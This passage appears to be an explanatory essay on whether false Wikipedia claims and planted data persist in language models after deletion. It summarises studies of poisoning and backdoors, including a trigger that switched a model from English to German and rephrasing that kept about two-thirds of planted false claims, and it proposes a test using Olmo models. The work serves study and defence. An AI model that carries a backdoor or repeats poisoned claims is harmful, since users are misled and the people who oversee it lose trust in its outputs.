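Developers who train a model from scratch on a corrected snapshot don't have to make it unlearn the false sentence, unless the sentence also appeared elsewhere in the training data. Kamali (2025) pointed out in *Introducing Wikipedia Monthly* that the official Wikipedia dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, dated from 2023. Anyone who used that dataset in July 2025, when Kamali was writing, would presumably have got many of the Woodard articles that stewards had just deleted or were about to delete.

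Wikimedia removes its own old snapshots after about six months, according to the archive *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*. Copies saved by other people remain, and researchers created this archive to keep edit records that Wikimedia would otherwise have deleted. Collections of web pages can also contain other sites' copies of a false article long after Wikipedia has deleted it.

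False claims can survive rewriting too. Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this on planted passages, the rephrasing removed the gibberish that backdoors depend on but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. A rewritten claim would also be harder to find, because a search for the original sentence would miss it.

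Developers may also build a new model by continuing to train an old one, so the new model starts with whatever the old one learned. Souly and colleagues tested continued training on a model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed the documents that planted it into the earlier data, but because they tested only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

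A false claim that editors later correct might fade from a model faster than a backdoor. The clean text in that experiment presumably never contained the trigger, so nothing in it directly contradicted what the model had learned. A corrected article about the engineer would name his real father each time the model read it. After editors delete a hoax, the next snapshot contains nothing about the subject to contradict it.

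DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl, states that once harmful content is in a model's parameters, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". Deleting a web page does remove nothing from an existing model, but the experiments with clean training and instruction tuning found that planted behaviour can weaken without a full retrain, though neither proved that it was gone. DFRLab supports its warning with the finding about 250 documents, which concerned a trigger phrase, not propaganda that a model repeats in answer to ordinary questions.

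Researchers could test whether false statements persist in models after editors remove them from Wikipedia, using models with published training data, such as the Olmo series. They would choose false statements that no news article had debunked. With web search turned off, they would put the same questions to a model whose training data included the statements and to a later one whose Wikipedia text did not. They would also ask about true statements of similar obscurity, in case the later model was better or worse at remembering minor facts. If the later model still repeated a false statement, the researchers could search its training data for copies of it from other sources.
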